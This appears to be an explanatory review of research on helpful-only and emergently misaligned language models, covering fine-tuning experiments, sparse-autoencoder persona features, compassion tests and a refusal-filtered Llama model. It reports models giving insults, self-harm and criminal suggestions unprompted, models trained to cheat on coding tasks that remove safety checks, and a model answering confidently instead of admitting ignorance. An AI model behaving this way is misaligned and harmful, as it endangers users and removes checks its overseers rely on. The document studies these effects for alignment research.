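Further training on harmless human-written data, or on examples of cheating at coding tasks, raised the rate of misaligned replies to as much as three times the original. The replies were still coherent, and the misaligned ones were mostly of the same kinds as before. Other kinds of good data lowered the rate or left it about the same.

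Unlike the helpful-only model, the ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o gave misaligned replies after training on human-written data only when it had also become noticeably incoherent. Once the researchers excluded the incoherent versions, fewer than 1% of its replies were misaligned. They did not establish why harmless data amplified the helpful-only model's faults, or whether other slightly misaligned models would react the same way. They point to earlier findings that even harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards. If that happened here, the helpful-only model may have had some remaining restraint that the new training weakened.

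### Spreading material or a bad character

The insults, self-harm instructions and dangerous advice closely match what the model had learned to give on request. The model may have begun giving them in response to similar messages that didn't ask for them. For example, people who ask about self-harm may describe their troubles first, so a model rewarded for answering them could learn to associate such troubles with self-harm instructions. If so, the behavior comes from particular training examples and is little evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness share a mechanism in general.

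The other possibility is that the training changed the model's character, as happens in emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found this effect in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

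The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features to see what had changed inside these models. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one to see its effect. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it reduced the bad behavior of the badly trained models.

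The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. Those characters behave badly in other ways, so the model misbehaves well beyond the subject it was trained on.

This account doesn't fit the helpful-only model well. The model's faults stayed within a few areas, and it showed no general malice. When trained on bad advice, it developed the same broad misalignment as the ordinary GPT-4o did, which suggests that it hadn't already taken on such a character. The spread of trained material therefore explains its faults better.

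The two problems also responded differently to good data, but this is weaker support than it seems. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, whereas harmless human-written data made the helpful-only model worse. However, GPT-4o had written the secure code, so the source of the data may explain the difference. Some good data also improved the helpful-only model or left it unchanged.

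The 44 prompts may have missed other faults as well. Models that the same researchers trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% for misalignment on these prompts, but in other tests they were more likely to answer confidently when they lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. A helpful-only model that shows a narrow problem on one set of prompts could therefore have a broader problem elsewhere. Measuring the toxic persona feature while the model recommends suicide would test more directly whether its character had changed.

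Safety training gave GPT-4o no meaningful protection against learning from bad examples, but it did seem to matter in reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded bad advice, a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. They suspect that a model's initial behavior has more influence on the result in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own replies. If it seldom writes malicious replies, there are few of them to reward.

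### Features of a helpful assistant

Training on bad advice also weakens some features. In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most and tested whether restoring them would improve the models. Restoring several of them did, and many of those related to answering questions or giving advice.

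The feature whose activity had fallen most was also the most effective at reducing misalignment. Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature because it is active on instructional and explanatory writing, and especially on the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Strengthening it reduced misaligned replies to below 1% in all the badly trained models without making them incoherent. Weakening such features in the original GPT-4o, however, made it misaligned only to a limited extent. He concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while features such as the toxic persona cause it.

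Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in the reward models trained on one value, whereas Dupré la Tour found that the features of a helpful assistant suppressed malice. These results are compatible because they involve different kinds of harm. Rewarding compliance discourages a model from refusing to explain how to build a bomb, but not from being kind to someone who asks for advice. Dupré la Tour's finding may also help explain why the helpful-only GPT-4o behaved acceptably in 93% of its replies, since it had learned to act as a helpful assistant.

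The evidence for that last step is indirect, because he tested models trained on bad advice rather than helpful-only models. The feature may also have more to do with tone than with values. Strengthening it made answers clear, neutral and practical, while weakening it made them creative and whimsical. A model that returns to its usual explanatory tone might stop being malicious just because explanatory writing is rarely malicious.

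### Helpfulness training and compassion for animals

Ordinary helpfulness training may weaken a value without teaching anything harmful. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic texts. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general help from the Dolly dataset and another on 5,000 coding examples. They tested how well each model considered animals' interests, using a language model as the judge.

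| Model | Compassion test, 30 English questions | Control questions within the test |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 60.2% | 56% |
| After helpfulness examples | 35.7% | 22% |
| After coding examples | 65.2% | 78% |

Many of the test questions are ordinary requests. In one, a farmer asks about culling and other ways to manage wild horses that are damaging the land. The helpfulness-trained model discussed culling, fencing, permits and costs without giving any weight to the horses, and scored 0%. The coding-trained model also suggested culling first, but it mentioned the ethical difficulties, fertility control and adoption, and scored 100%.

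The drop from 60.2% to 35.7% is large, and the same pattern appeared in other languages although all the training was in English. Reinforcement learning with different helpfulness data gave a similar ranking, as the model scored 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training. But both models lost much of their initial compassion score, so coding training doesn't always preserve compassion. They also had different reward models, which could explain part of the gap between them.

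Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness training interferes with the model's representation of compassion, while coding relies on other representations. They did not measure any representations, and they acknowledge that the helpfulness-trained model may have become worse in general, since its score on the control questions fell from 56% to 22%. Dolly contains errors and poorly written answers. If it also taught the model to reply briefly, the model would have had less room to mention an animal's interests.

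A test of broader moral reasoning was inconclusive. On its English questions, the coding-trained model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness-trained one in one run but only 2.8 points higher in another, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't train a model on a third kind of data, such as mathematics, for comparison, so they can't tell whether helpfulness data is unusually harmful or coding data is unusually harmless.

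In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the plain Llama 3.1 8B, which wasn't trained on the texts about compassion, scored 10.2% on this compassion test. The model trained on Dolly still scored well above that, so it had probably kept some of what it learned from the texts. The comparison is rough, because a plain language model hasn't learned to answer questions and may score badly for that reason alone. In the same paper, two instruction datasets affected compassion scores to similar degrees, so general training in answering questions may not have a fixed effect on compassion.

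The study is reasonable evidence that a developer can weaken a value by training on data that never mentions it, but weaker evidence that helpfulness itself is the cause. The value also came from a small amount of training shortly beforehand, so the harmlessness of a finished assistant might be harder or easier to weaken.

### A model built by filtering out refusals

*Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make a helpful-only model without specifically rewarding harmful answers. The researchers wanted a model that could judge replies by any safety policy a developer chose, without applying its own.

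The researchers started with the plain Llama 3.1 8B and a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The collection's publishers had removed toxic conversations. The researchers used a classifier to find refusals, then removed the first refusal in each conversation and everything after it. They then trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. They dropped the pairs in which the better reply was a refusal and added new pairs in which the worse reply was a refusal.

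For comparison, they trained an ordinary assistant on the same data without the changes. They then trained a copy of that assistant further on harmful questions with compliant answers, using the published Shadow Alignment method. Because the three models share a starting point, this is one of the better comparisons between ways of removing harmlessness.

| Test | Ordinary assistant | Refusals filtered out | Trained to comply afterwards |
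|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on sensitive prompts | 53.0% | 15.1% | 21.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.6 | 63.5 | 63.0 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 63.2 | 66.3 | 23.4 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 49.4 | 47.7 | 34.0 |
| Difficult user questions (Arena-Hard) | 21.6 | 24.6 | 4.1 |
| Factual questions left unanswered (SimpleQA) | 20.0% | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| Correct when it answered (SimpleQA) | 4.6% | 4.8% | 3.6% |

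Filtering removed most of the refusals and left general ability about the same. Training to comply removed fewer refusals and seriously reduced general ability, especially in maths. The harmful content may not have caused that loss, since brief training on any narrow set of examples can make a model lose other skills.

The last two rows imply that, for every 1,000 questions, the ordinary assistant gave about 37 correct answers and 763 wrong ones, while the filtered model gave about 46 correct answers and 930 wrong ones. The 167 additional wrong answers are a loss of honesty, since an honest assistant should admit when it doesn't know something. Ko and colleagues instead take these rows as a sign that helpfulness and honesty need not conflict, because the filtered model was no less accurate when it chose to answer.

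The likely cause is the filter. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier doesn't distinguish "I can't help with that" from "I don't know." The loss is therefore partly due to carelessly filtered data and isn't a necessary result of leaving out harmlessness. Deleting a refusal direction carries a similar risk because that direction overlaps with the one for admitting ignorance, but here the experimenters grouped the two kinds of refusal themselves.

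The researchers also collected 196 pairs of replies in which the more helpful one was harmful and the less helpful one was safe, and asked each model which was better. The ordinary assistant chose the more helpful reply 30.1% of the time and the filtered model 69.9%. Models in the study that refused less chose the more helpful reply more often. A model's tendency to refuse thus seems to affect how it rates replies, although some of the ordinary assistant's choices that were counted as errors may have reflected a considered preference for safety.

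Ko and colleagues measured ability, refusals, the judging of replies and factual accuracy, but not how the filtered model answers someone who is lonely or short of money. Their tests therefore don't show whether it would suggest something harmful to a user who hadn't asked for it. The helpful-only GPT-4o might have passed similar ability tests while recommending suicide to some users.

### How the method changes the result

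The clearest cases of harm on innocent requests come from the helpful-only GPT-4o. Its developers had rewarded it for harmful answers, so these cases can't show what happens when a developer only leaves out harmlessness training.

The assistants of 2022, the LLaMA model without safety examples and Ko and colleagues' filtered model come closer to that case. All three were more willing to help with harmful requests or refused them less, and none of the three studies reports a pattern of unprompted cruelty. This fits the behaviour-only view, which predicts trouble only where the training teaches it. But the studies did not test for rare cruelty, and the models differ from GPT-4o in size, age and data as well as in method.

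There is less evidence about assistants whose developers trained them for harmlessness and then undid that training. Some of Anthropic's helpful-only versions may be of this kind, but the results covered earlier, such as Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, are mainly about capability and don't show how such a model would treat a user with an everyday problem. The biology experts' complaints about overconfident plans are closer to evidence about conduct, but they concern specialist work.

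Researchers could separate these explanations with a fairly small experiment. They could take a model whose training data had only been filtered to remove refusals, train one copy to answer harmful requests and another to answer the same number of harmless ones, and give all three models the 44 prompts. If only the copy trained on harmful requests offered insults or recommended suicide, the cause would be the material it had learned. If the filtered model did so too, harmlessness training must normally supply some of the decency users expect in ordinary conversation.
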